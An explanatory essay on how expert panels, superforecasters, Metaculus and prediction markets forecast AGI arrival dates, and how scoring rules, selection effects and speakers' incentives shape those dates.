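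## What expert panels, superforecasters and forecasting platforms predict

Few of the researchers in the 2023 survey had thought hard about when AI would match people, and all of them received the same $50 regardless of accuracy. Expert panels and forecasting platforms try to get better forecasts by returning to the same questions and rewarding accuracy. Their forecasts for AGI still range from 2030 to the late 2050s.

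### Who sits on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

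The institute wanted experts a policymaker would be likely to consult. It invited highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, contributors to leading models, think-tank staff and people from TIME's lists of the most influential figures in AI. Participants could also recommend colleagues. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists took part, half the response rate of the AI Impacts survey.

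The people who accepted the invitation differed from those first invited in ways that could affect their timelines. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who work on risks from AI, compared with 14% of those first invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those first invited. To correct for this, the institute weights the answers, counting each lab employee as about two respondents and each effective altruist as less than half of one. The weights barely changed the overall results, but they can't correct for anything the institute didn't measure, such as how interested someone already was in AGI.

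Each survey has five or six questions. The surveys are meant to be monthly, but the eighth came about ten months after the first. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, with extra prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations.

In the panel's first three waves, economists, industry employees and the other two groups of experts differed little in how fast they expected AI to progress, and the differences were rarely statistically significant.

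### What the 2050 figure means

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the demanding version of AGI described at the start. The system has to beat a 90th-percentile professional as that person performed in 2025, so the bar doesn't rise as professionals get better by using AI. It also has to do this in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one stubborn profession is enough to delay AGI. (A footnote to the published results describes the bar as "top human performance", which is higher than the one in the question.)

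Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system existed. They then gave the year they would expect this, assuming it happened. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

Multiplying by 0.8 removes the assumption that the panel agrees on AGI before 2100:

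| By | Chance, assuming it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, which puts the year halfway between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057. A smooth curve that flattens in its later years would give 2056. If the superforecasters' answers are spread out like the experts', their 50% year is about 2054.

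These dates are approximate, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year. A panel of three might answer 80% and 2035, 95% and 2050, and 40% and 2080. The medians are again 80% and 2050, so the shortcut again gives 2057. But if each person's curve rises as steeply as the one above, the three reach even odds in the early 2040s, about 2052, and some time after 2100, which makes the median 2052. The institute could do this calculation with the real answers, and the result would be worth publishing.

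The 2057 figure is fairer than 2050 for comparisons with other forecasts, because some of them, such as AI Impacts' 2047, already allow for respondents who answered "never". The table also shows a large gap between the panel and the executives. Dario Amodei put the chance of powerful AI within ten years at about 90%, while the median expert gives LEAP's version about a 20% chance by 2039. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

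### Expected impact since 2025

The institute has also asked again how large AI's impact will be by 2040, a question from its first wave. Panelists assigned probabilities to levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, "technology of the decade", and electricity is at level 8, "technology of the century". Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10.

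Over nine months, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. These averages cover only people who answered both times. About three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer.

The chance that experts give to level 9 or above, where AI would matter at least as much as farming, rose only from 32% to 35%. The share of experts who consider level 8, which is comparable to electricity, the most likely outcome rose more, from 38% to 53%. Todd found that the superforecasters had underestimated recent progress by more than the experts had.

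### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's practice of asking what its own panelists will say caused a problem in the first wave. The survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" one, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can make coffee in some homes. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

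The panelists hadn't given those probabilities. The question was what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 25% chance that progress will be rapid, that 90% of the panel will say so if it is, and that 10% will say so even if it isn't. The average share this expert should expect is

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

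LEAP scores this question by squared error, so 30% is also the expert's best answer. Another expert might give the same number but, unlike the first, be certain that exactly 30% of the panel will choose "rapid".

Critics spotted the error soon after the report came out in November 2025. By early December the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also acknowledged that the original summary should have said "best match", because a panelist who expected less progress than the slow scenario still had to choose one of the three.

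The institute sensibly asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Anyone can count votes, so the institute can reward accurate answers. The disputed question was only one of 18, and Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, replied to critics that several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings.

Correcting the report doesn't change how the panelists understood the question, though. At least one superforecaster admitted giving his own probability instead of a vote share, and others may well have done the same, so the 23% is an unknown mixture of the two. Some critics also think that calling so much progress "slow" pushed answers upward. A member of the research team replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. It seems safest to leave the 23% out of any comparison with executives' dates.

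Respondents to the 2026 AGI question estimate the probability of a majority vote directly, which avoids the main problem. Their answers still combine a forecast about technology with one about opinion. For example, if AGI arrives in 2045 and the panel takes three years to agree that it has, the right answer is 2048.

### How scoring rewards honesty

Forecasting researchers call a scoring rule "proper" if people get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The best known is the Brier score. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is

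(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 30% chance:

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes q and states p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. This would not hold if the penalty were just the distance between p and the outcome x, without the square. A forecaster who believes 30% would then expect 0.42 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%, and so would do better by calling the event impossible.

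Metaculus, a forecasting website, applies the same principle with a logarithmic rule. Users state a probability or, for a date, draw a probability curve, and they can change their forecast at any time. The site combines these forecasts into a community prediction that gives recent ones more weight. On most questions, users compete for points and leaderboard rank, not money.

Prediction markets get a similar effect through trading. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 15 cents implies a chance of roughly 15%. A trader who believes the chance is 30% expects to gain 15 cents per contract by buying. These purchases push the price up until traders no longer expect to profit from buying.

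### The Metaculus dates

Metaculus has two well-known AGI questions. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier one. Its tests include a text-based Turing test, a set of language puzzles, the mathematics section of the SAT and an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August. It requires a single integrated system that can:

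- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which human judges ask difficult questions and do their best to unmask the machine
- control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions in many subjects
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt

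Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the Metaculus question, can be settled in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that does everything on the list, its developers can credibly state that it could, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can vote. Manifold's version also requires at least 75% in every exam subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that Metaculus had removed that condition from its page by March 2026, so a question's written criteria can change.

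Language models passed 90% on the exam questions some time ago, so the Metaculus date now depends mostly on the Turing test and the model car task. LEAP's definition has little to do with either, since it covers the work of every accountant and lawyer but doesn't involve robots. A company could meet the Metaculus criteria with a system that is far too expensive to sell.

The community's median dates have moved a lot:

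| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI | Middle half of the general AI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | 2026–2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 2028–2045 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 2029–2041 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 2028–2036 |

According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts of this kind went from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. For a question that opened in 2020, that is a move from around 2070 to around 2030. Later changes have been smaller, but the forecast date for general AI still slipped by three years during 2025 and moved more than two years closer between Metaculus's June and July figures. The July forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

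Over the 17 months in the table, these swings almost cancel out. The July 2026 median is seven months later than the February 2025 median, which gives an r of about 0.4. A consistent forecaster who had learned nothing new would have moved their median later at a broadly similar rate. Quoting only part of the period would be misleading, because the median moved much earlier from June to July but later during 2025.

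The site's forecasts are also sometimes inconsistent with each other. In July the median gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. This is partly because the forecasts are so lopsided that the median of a sum is later than the sum of the medians. The gap question also had only 357 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for the general AI question.

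### Betting on an announcement

Real-money markets on AGI mostly avoid defining it. On Kalshi, an American exchange, traders bet on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists OpenAI as the source that settles the bet. In spring 2026, prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

Such prices forecast what OpenAI will say publicly, though people sometimes cite them as the market's AGI timeline. Traders have to consider OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its lawyers, and Sam Altman's dislike of the term "AGI". OpenAI could build AGI without ever calling it that, or use the term for a system that few outsiders would accept as AGI.

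Polymarket, another exchange, had a similar contract that accepted an announcement from any official representative by the end of 2026. Traders would have had to decide whether Greg Brockman's statement of personal belief in September counted as an announcement, which depends more on the meaning of the word than on AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that users of prediction markets and Metaculus constantly run into this kind of problem with resolution criteria.

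The Polymarket contract was also thinly traded. In June 2026 Struct listed 504 traders and a total volume of $78,000, or about $155 per trader. A market on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company at the end of that month had about 40 times the volume. Struct put the AGI market's liquidity, roughly the money available to trade against, at about $9,000. One enthusiast could move the price in a market that small, and experts would have little incentive to research the question because they could earn only a modest sum by correcting a mistaken price.

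### When the payoff is decades away

Traders have less incentive to bet on distant dates, even in a busy market. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2050 if AGI exists by then, and a trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere believes the chance is 60%. A dollar in 24 years is worth 39 cents today, so the trader should pay at most 0.6 × 39, or 23 cents. A bet against AGI is worth 0.4 × 39, or 16 cents, and costs $1 minus the contract's price, so it makes sense only if the contract trades above 84 cents. At any price between 23 and 84 cents, the trader does better by investing elsewhere.

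The price could therefore be almost anything without anyone having a reason to correct it. For a contract that pays out in three years, the same trader would stay out only if the price were between 53 and 64 cents. An exchange can narrow that range by paying interest on traders' deposits.

Points have a similar weakness. Metaculus scheduled its general AI question to close in December 2199. A user who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in the 2030s or after 2100 will live to see a score only if it arrives in the 2030s, so they would earn the most points by putting all the probability there. The scoring rule is still proper in theory, but it now favors early dates. Many users presumably forecast out of interest and answer honestly anyway, so the size of the effect is unclear.

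An extreme case is the Metaculus question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. The community forecast in July was 1%. A forecaster who believed the probability was 20% would still score best by entering 0%, because forecasters can receive points only if humans survive.

LEAP has the same difficulty with its AGI question, since it can't pay anyone in 2026 for being right about 2050. The institute partly solves this by also asking about nearer events, such as METR's time horizon at the end of 2026, and then checking whether the people who forecast those well have different views of the long run. Their record should be informative, but someone could predict next year's benchmarks accurately and still be wrong about whether AI will ever do every office job. As Sarma and colleagues point out, no AGI forecast has yet resolved, so nobody has a track record on the question itself.

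AI systems may soon make many of these forecasts. Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*, reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind. A program can produce a forecast for 2050 without the incentive of a prize, which a human forecaster might not live to collect. But researchers don't yet know how well AI forecasters perform on less traditional questions, including those that depend on another event happening first. LEAP's question about the year of AGI is one of these, and its answer may be decades away.

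## How selection shapes each group's average

The organizers of the LEAP panel reweighted its answers partly because people with ties to effective altruism had joined unusually often. This is an example of a selection effect, in which the make-up of a group distorts its average. Selection can happen at four points: when people choose a field or an employer, when a researcher chooses whom to ask, when those people choose whether to answer, and when others choose which answers to repeat. A group's average can differ greatly from the wider population's even if everyone is honest and nobody changes their mind.

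### Who joins

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people expect AGI soon, and that they are three times as likely as the rest to join an AI lab. If 3% of them join, along with 1% of the other 800, the lab gains 6 people who expect AGI soon and 8 who don't. So 43% of its staff expect AGI soon, compared with 20% of the population. In general, if a share p of the population holds a view, and holding it makes someone k times as likely to join, the share inside the lab is

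kp / (kp + 1 − p)

The filter multiplies the odds by k. In the example, odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4. Later filters multiply the odds again. If the staff who expect AGI soon are also 1.5 times as likely to answer a survey, and journalists are twice as likely to quote their answers, the odds reach 9 to 4, so about 69% of the quoted staff would expect AGI soon.

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that selection can skew a group's average even when forecasters are unbiased, as long as their guesses are noisy and the optimists are the ones who enter the field. Suppose AGI is 30 years away, and people's guesses form a bell curve around 30 years with a standard deviation of 10. If only those who guess less than 20 years go into AI, their average guess is about 15 years. Surveying more of them would measure that average more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to 30.

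AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that experts give early dates partly because optimists are more likely to enter the field. It treats a person's timeline as depending on both what they know about AI and separate traits such as general optimism. It estimates that the resulting bias is decades, and larger among AGI specialists than among other AI researchers.

Selection plausibly makes the average forecast of AGI-focused groups earlier, but the size of the effect is hard to confirm. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, people who had attended AGI conferences gave a median of 2040, and respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers gave 2050. Selection may not explain all of that ten-year gap.

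People also join AI companies for reasons other than their timelines. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company of true believers, effective altruists and people hoping to profit from its stock market listing. The last group may also lean toward short timelines, since people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to want the shares. But some people who expect AGI soon think it will be dangerous and refuse to help build it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, and his short timelines now count toward the advocates' average instead of the company's.

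### Who is asked

Regional differences show how much the choice of sample can affect a survey's average. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the forecast wait for HLMI was 30 years among researchers educated in Asia and 74 years among those educated in North America. In a hypothetical survey of only these two groups, raising the Asian-educated share from 20% to 40% would lower the simple average of the waits from 65 years to 56, even if no one changed their forecast.

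Seniority and citation counts did not predict respondents' HLMI dates in the same survey, so surveying only famous professors would probably have produced similar dates. Surveying researchers from a single continent could have produced very different dates.

Selection also shapes forecasting communities. Superforecasters earn the title mostly on geopolitical questions, where predicting little change is often right, and this may favor people who are slow to predict upheaval. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, its superforecasters gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060 and a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Their forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

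Metaculus has nearly the opposite filter. Its users choose their own questions, so those who forecast AGI there are at least interested in it.

LEAP's economists and industry employees gave similar forecasts, which is some evidence that their professions don't strongly select for particular views on AI. But all of them had accepted an invitation to spend hours thinking about AI. If the invitation mostly attracted people with similar views, the professions could differ more than these forecasts suggest.

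### Who answers

When a share r of the people invited to a survey respond, the error in its average is

(1 − r) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

The response rate in the 2023 researcher survey was 15%. If the 85% who did not respond would have given forecasts 10 years later on average, the survey's average was 8.5 years earlier than the average for everyone invited. Doubling the response rate would reduce that error only to 7 years, assuming the difference between the two groups stayed the same. A low response rate does not bias the average if the two groups agree, so finding out what non-respondents think matters more than collecting a few more answers.

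Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could observe, but it can't rule out that people who find questions about AGI silly were underrepresented, because nobody has a list of such people from which to calculate a response rate.

Müller and Bostrom tried a more direct check. They picked 17 of the highly cited researchers who hadn't answered and pressed them to respond, and two did. This is the right method, but two answers are too few to show anything, and the 15 who still didn't answer may be the ones with the most unusual views.

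### Whose statement gets reported

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* illustrates the last filter with an example in which ten people each write a book about the year 2050. Each expects AI in a different decade of the 21st century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the others have no reason to. If each prediction is placed at the middle of its decade, all ten average 2050, but the five published ones average 2025.

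This argument explains how the bias could arise but doesn't measure it. Something similar does happen with executives. Satya Nadella said AI was nowhere close to AGI but gave no date, so his view can't push an average of executives' dates later. When Dario Amodei gave a range, headlines usually quoted the earlier end.

Reporters don't always favor early dates, though, as the exaggerated stories about Kokotajlo moving his forecast later showed. Newspapers may prefer forecasts that change, in either direction, to ones that stay the same. Measuring this selection would require collecting all the forecasts a group of people made over a period and comparing them with the ones that made the news.

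### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and the American public mostly the same questions, which gives the clearest recent comparison of people inside and outside a lab. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, describes the method. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from every department and did not weight their answers.

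| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
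| Unemployment rate most of them expect in 2030 | About 8% or lower (workers) | Above 12% |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The unemployment figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), which gives the current US rate as 4.2%. Anthropic's economists calculated the growth figures by feeding each respondent's answers into their model of the economy. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap. At 17.1% growth a year, the economy would double in about four and a half years.

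The two groups agree on more than the table suggests. Respondents estimated when AI could do each of eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional. The groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. Sacher and colleagues also found that people who think AI will do more of their own job expect higher national unemployment, and that this link is nearly the same in both groups. So the two groups seem to reason about the job market in much the same way but start from different expectations of AI.

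If Anthropic drew its staff from the whole American public, selection by belief alone would have to be very strong to explain the Nobel result. Raising the share from 39% to 91% multiplies the odds by 16, so people who expect such a discovery would have to be 16 times as likely as others to end up among the responding staff. But the people who might plausibly work at Anthropic aren't a random sample of the public. If 77% of them already expected a Nobel-level discovery, the factor of three from the invented lab would be enough.

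Differences in occupation matter more for the questions about people's own jobs. Mechanics and workers in production and transport expected AI to take over the least of their work, while people in technology, business and finance expected it to take over more, as did Anthropic's staff. A company with few truck drivers would therefore have a higher average than the public even if its staff had ordinary views about AI.

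The surveys also handled uncertainty differently. Adults could choose "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Anthropic excluded these answers from each result. If the share of "don't know" answers to the Nobel question was within that range, 31% to 34% of all the adults asked said yes. Staff had no "don't know" option but could skip a question.

Staff who didn't take the poll could matter more. If half the company had answered, for example, the share of all employees who expect a Nobel-level discovery could be anywhere from 46% to 96%.

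Anthropic also collected 23,075 answers in 48 hours from visitors to an online quiz about the economy. The quiz had twice as many participants as the Morning Consult survey, but it is a poorer guide to public opinion because its participants had chosen to visit an AI company's website.

### What insiders can see

Insiders might also expect faster AI progress for reasons other than selection. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* considers the possibility that human-level AI really is close and the people nearest the work notice first. Other AI researchers would then learn some of what these specialists know, and the public would learn it last. The three groups would give progressively later dates, the same order that selection would produce. AI Impacts also raises the possibility that people are overoptimistic about their own projects.

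The argument that specialists have better information is stronger now than when they were a small academic community. Anthropic's staff can often try unreleased models, and they have larger budgets for AI than most workers. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, reports that Claude writes over 80% of the code merged into the company's repository. People who see this every day have evidence about AI that occasional chatbot users don't have.

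Changes in the public's answers also suggest that news about AI affects people's expectations. Morning Consult repeated the survey in late September with 7,613 adults, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. Chance wouldn't normally produce a five-point rise in samples of this size, and the public's makeup can't have changed much in a month. OpenAI had announced its "AGI era" between the two surveys, which may have informed people or only excited them.

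But access to stronger models is probably not the main explanation, because staff would then also say that AI can do more today, and they largely don't. They may instead be seeing how quickly models improve inside the company, or they may be more optimistic.

Experience doesn't always make people more optimistic, either. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any subgroup. METR suspects the staff were thinking of its earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Access to information also leaves much unexplained, since Sarma and colleagues describe wide disagreement among coworkers.

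### How to tell the two apart

A single survey can't separate selection from better information, because it measures people's views only after they have joined. Someone would have to ask applicants for their forecasts before they start, then ask again a year later. Applicants who don't get the job would serve as a comparison group. With invented numbers for the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the results might look like this:

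| | At application | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the lab | 70% | 90% |
| Applied but didn't join | 70% | 78% |
| General public | 39% | 45% |

After a year, the gap between staff and the public is 45 points. Selection accounts for 31 of these points, which were there before anyone started work. Another two appeared because applicants' views rose slightly faster than the public's, whether or not they joined the lab. The remaining 12 are the effect of working there.

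Those 12 points could still reflect the influence of colleagues or of owning shares, as well as inside information. A lab could isolate the effect of inside information by giving randomly chosen new employees access to unreleased models a few months before the others, and comparing the two groups' forecasts in the meantime. Wilmers and colleagues already follow the same employees over time to study output, and found that it rose as people adopted new AI tools, so the company could study forecasts in a similar way.

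The study would also have to follow people who leave. Suppose 70 of 100 new employees expect a breakthrough, and 20 of the 30 doubters quit. The share who expect one rises from 70% to 88% without anyone changing their mind, but a survey of the remaining staff would make it look as if working at the lab had persuaded people.

An easier test would use Anthropic's existing data. If employees who rarely see unreleased models expect the same progress as those who use them daily, information from those models probably isn't the main cause of the gap. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, says Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, which suggests another test. If that experience explains the gap, the public's expectations in early 2028 should look much like the staff's in August 2026, provided the survey asks about the same number of years ahead.

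## How incentives and audiences shift a stated date

Someone who joins an AI company because they expect AGI soon may be entirely sincere about the date. Once they work there, though, they also gain or lose from what other people believe about it. The same is true to some degree of every group that states timelines, and each has reasons to lean in both directions:

| Group | Reasons to give a near date | Reasons to give a distant date |
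|---|---|---|
| Executives | Raising capital, recruiting, getting politicians' attention | Avoiding regulation, public anger and the embarrassment of a miss |
| Advocates of strict rules | Urgency, which helps to pass laws and raise donations | Keeping their credibility if the date passes |
| Critics of hype | Not looking foolish when models improve | A reputation for sobriety, and more attention for harms AI already causes |
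| Academics | Students and grants follow an exciting field | Professional caution, and funding for methods the companies don't use |

The audience an executive cares about most can change quickly. During a funding round, an executive probably cares more about investors than regulators, but that may change a month later when a legislature takes up a bill.

Barfield (2025) observes in *Startups and academics clash* that near dates help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware and energy. However, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic would list public anger at AI and its data centers as a key risk for investors. Academics face a milder pressure. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that talk of superhuman AI provokes an "immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction.

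### Motives on the record

Observers infer most of these motives from a person's position. If a near date would help a company raise money, for example, they suppose that this is why its chief executive gave one. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarizes a book by the journalist Kevin Roose that portrays Sam Altman as a salesman and Dario Amodei as a man who thinks he must build dangerous AI before someone reckless does. Both portraits are plausible, but they are interpretations.

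Direct evidence is rarer. The best source is Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from being a nonprofit. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case made many of the founders' private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

While the founders were planning OpenAI's launch in November 2015, Musk proposed one announcement for the public and a longer, more technical one for recruits. He also wanted to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion, and promised to cover any shortfall himself, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In December he wrote that the whole point of the release was to attract talent. None of these emails contains a date for AGI, but they show founders of an AI company choosing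 a number partly for how it would sound and planning different versions for different readers.

Advocates sometimes state their motives openly. A 2025 introduction to AI risk argued that AGI could arrive by 2030 and told readers that believing this was what would most likely make people take the risk seriously. Its author also preferred being open about their real views to controlling the message, so the motive doesn't show that the date was insincere.

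### Cheap talk

Economists call a claim cheap talk if making it carries no penalty, it binds nobody and it can't be checked. Most predicted AGI dates fit this definition, at least until the date arrives. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such a claim when the speaker and listener want different things.

Suppose the wait for AGI could be anything from 0 to 20 years, with every length equally likely. An executive knows the true wait and gives a government a date. The government then plans for the average of the waits it considers possible. The executive wants it to plan for AGI two years earlier than AGI will arrive. If the government believed every date, the executive would state one two years too early. The government would learn to add the two years back, the executive would subtract more, and exact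 dates would soon carry no information.

Vague claims can remain credible. In the most informative stable outcome, the executive says "soon" if the wait is under 14 years and "late" if it is longer. The government plans for the middle of the range, which is a wait of 7 years if it hears "soon" and 17 if it hears "late". An executive who knows that the wait is exactly 14 years would like the government to plan for 12, which is equally far from 7 and 17, so either word suits this executive equally well. Anyone with a shorter wait prefers "soon" and anyone with a longer one prefers "late", so no executive gains by lying.

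In general, let b be the speaker's lean as a share of the whole range, which here is 2/20, or 0.1. The number of ranges the speaker can convey is at most the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

A lean of one year allows three ranges, and a lean of two years allows two. A lean of five years or more allows only one, so the government learns nothing.

In the example, "late" is more informative than "soon" because it covers only 6 years rather than 14. A distant date from someone who benefits from near ones therefore narrows the range of possible dates more than another near date would. Similarly, a critic of hype's admission that AGI might be close is more informative than another prediction that it isn't.

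In practice, executives don't know when AGI will arrive, and governments don't know exactly how biased an executive is. Speakers also have reputations to protect, though that restrains them only weakly when the date is 15 years away. The model is still useful for correcting the common habit of treating a biased speaker's date as worthless, or of subtracting a fixed number of years from it.

A second audience can make cheap talk more informative, as Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989). Suppose an executive wants investors to plan for AGI four years earlier than the executive expects it, and regulators to plan for it two years later. Speaking only to investors, the executive could convey little more than whether AGI is 0–18 or 18–20 years away. If both audiences hear one public statement and matter equally to the executive, the two biases partly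 cancel, leaving a net bias of one year, and the statement can distinguish three ranges. Whether private remarks are franker than public ones therefore depends on who hears them.

A claim is better evidence of what someone believes when making it would hurt a person who doesn't believe it more than one who does. For example, an executive who bets $1 million at even odds on AGI by 2030 expects to gain $200,000 if they think the chance is 60%, and to lose $600,000 if they think it is 20%. Legal liability for false statements, contracts that pay out on a certain date, and published tests that outsiders can grade can have a similar effect. Public anger is less useful for telling sincere claims from insincere ones, because people who give near dates attract it whether or not they believe them.

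### One speaker, several audiences

The best available test of whether speakers tailor their dates to their audience is to compare what one speaker told different audiences about the same event at nearly the same time. If the statements were made months apart, the speaker may have learned something in between.

These are some of the closest matches:

| Speaker | To a narrower audience | To the public | Time apart | Same event? |
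|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | Senators: in 2–3 years AI might enable large-scale biological attacks | Podcast: in 2–3 years AI might pass for an educated person in an hour's conversation | 2 weeks | No |
| Altman, January 2025 | Donald Trump, by phone: AGI during his term | Bloomberg: AGI probably during his term | About 2 weeks | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2025 | White House: expects powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Amodei: possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | About a month | Nearly |
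| Musk, winter 2025–26 | Staff of xAI, his AI company: it could reach AGI as soon as 2026 | Davos: AI smarter than any person by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | About a month | Not quite |
| Huang, 2026 | Investors: the industry can claim AGI "for many tasks" | Social media: "AGI has arrived" | 12 days | No |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | METR: research speed-up just under 2, plausibly above it | Risk report: not yet a factor of 2 | Same report | Yes |

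(The accounts of the phone call and the xAI meeting come from The New York Times and Business Insider. The last row compares a pace, not a date.)

The years barely change from one audience to another, but the qualifiers and the event being predicted do. Anthropic left out "possibly" and the outer limit of 2030 in its policy requests to the White House. Amodei gave senators a forecast about a weapon and a podcaster a forecast about conversation, both with a range of two to three years. Lawmakers have more reason to care about weapons, so the difference isn't dishonest, but someone who remembered only the number would think he had made the same forecast twice.

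Investors didn't hear the boldest claims. Jensen Huang was more careful on the earnings call than on social media, perhaps because a company's lawyers worry more about earnings calls. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra between the two statements, so he may simply have been impressed by it. According to VandeHei, many of Altman's former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things, but on this occasion he apparently told a president and a journalist the same thing.

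Six cases can't establish much, especially since private remarks reach the public only when someone leaks or publishes them. Matching dates are evidence that a speaker isn't telling each audience what it wants to hear, but they don't rule out exaggeration. Senators can listen to podcasts, so a speaker who wants to exaggerate has to give both audiences the same inflated date.

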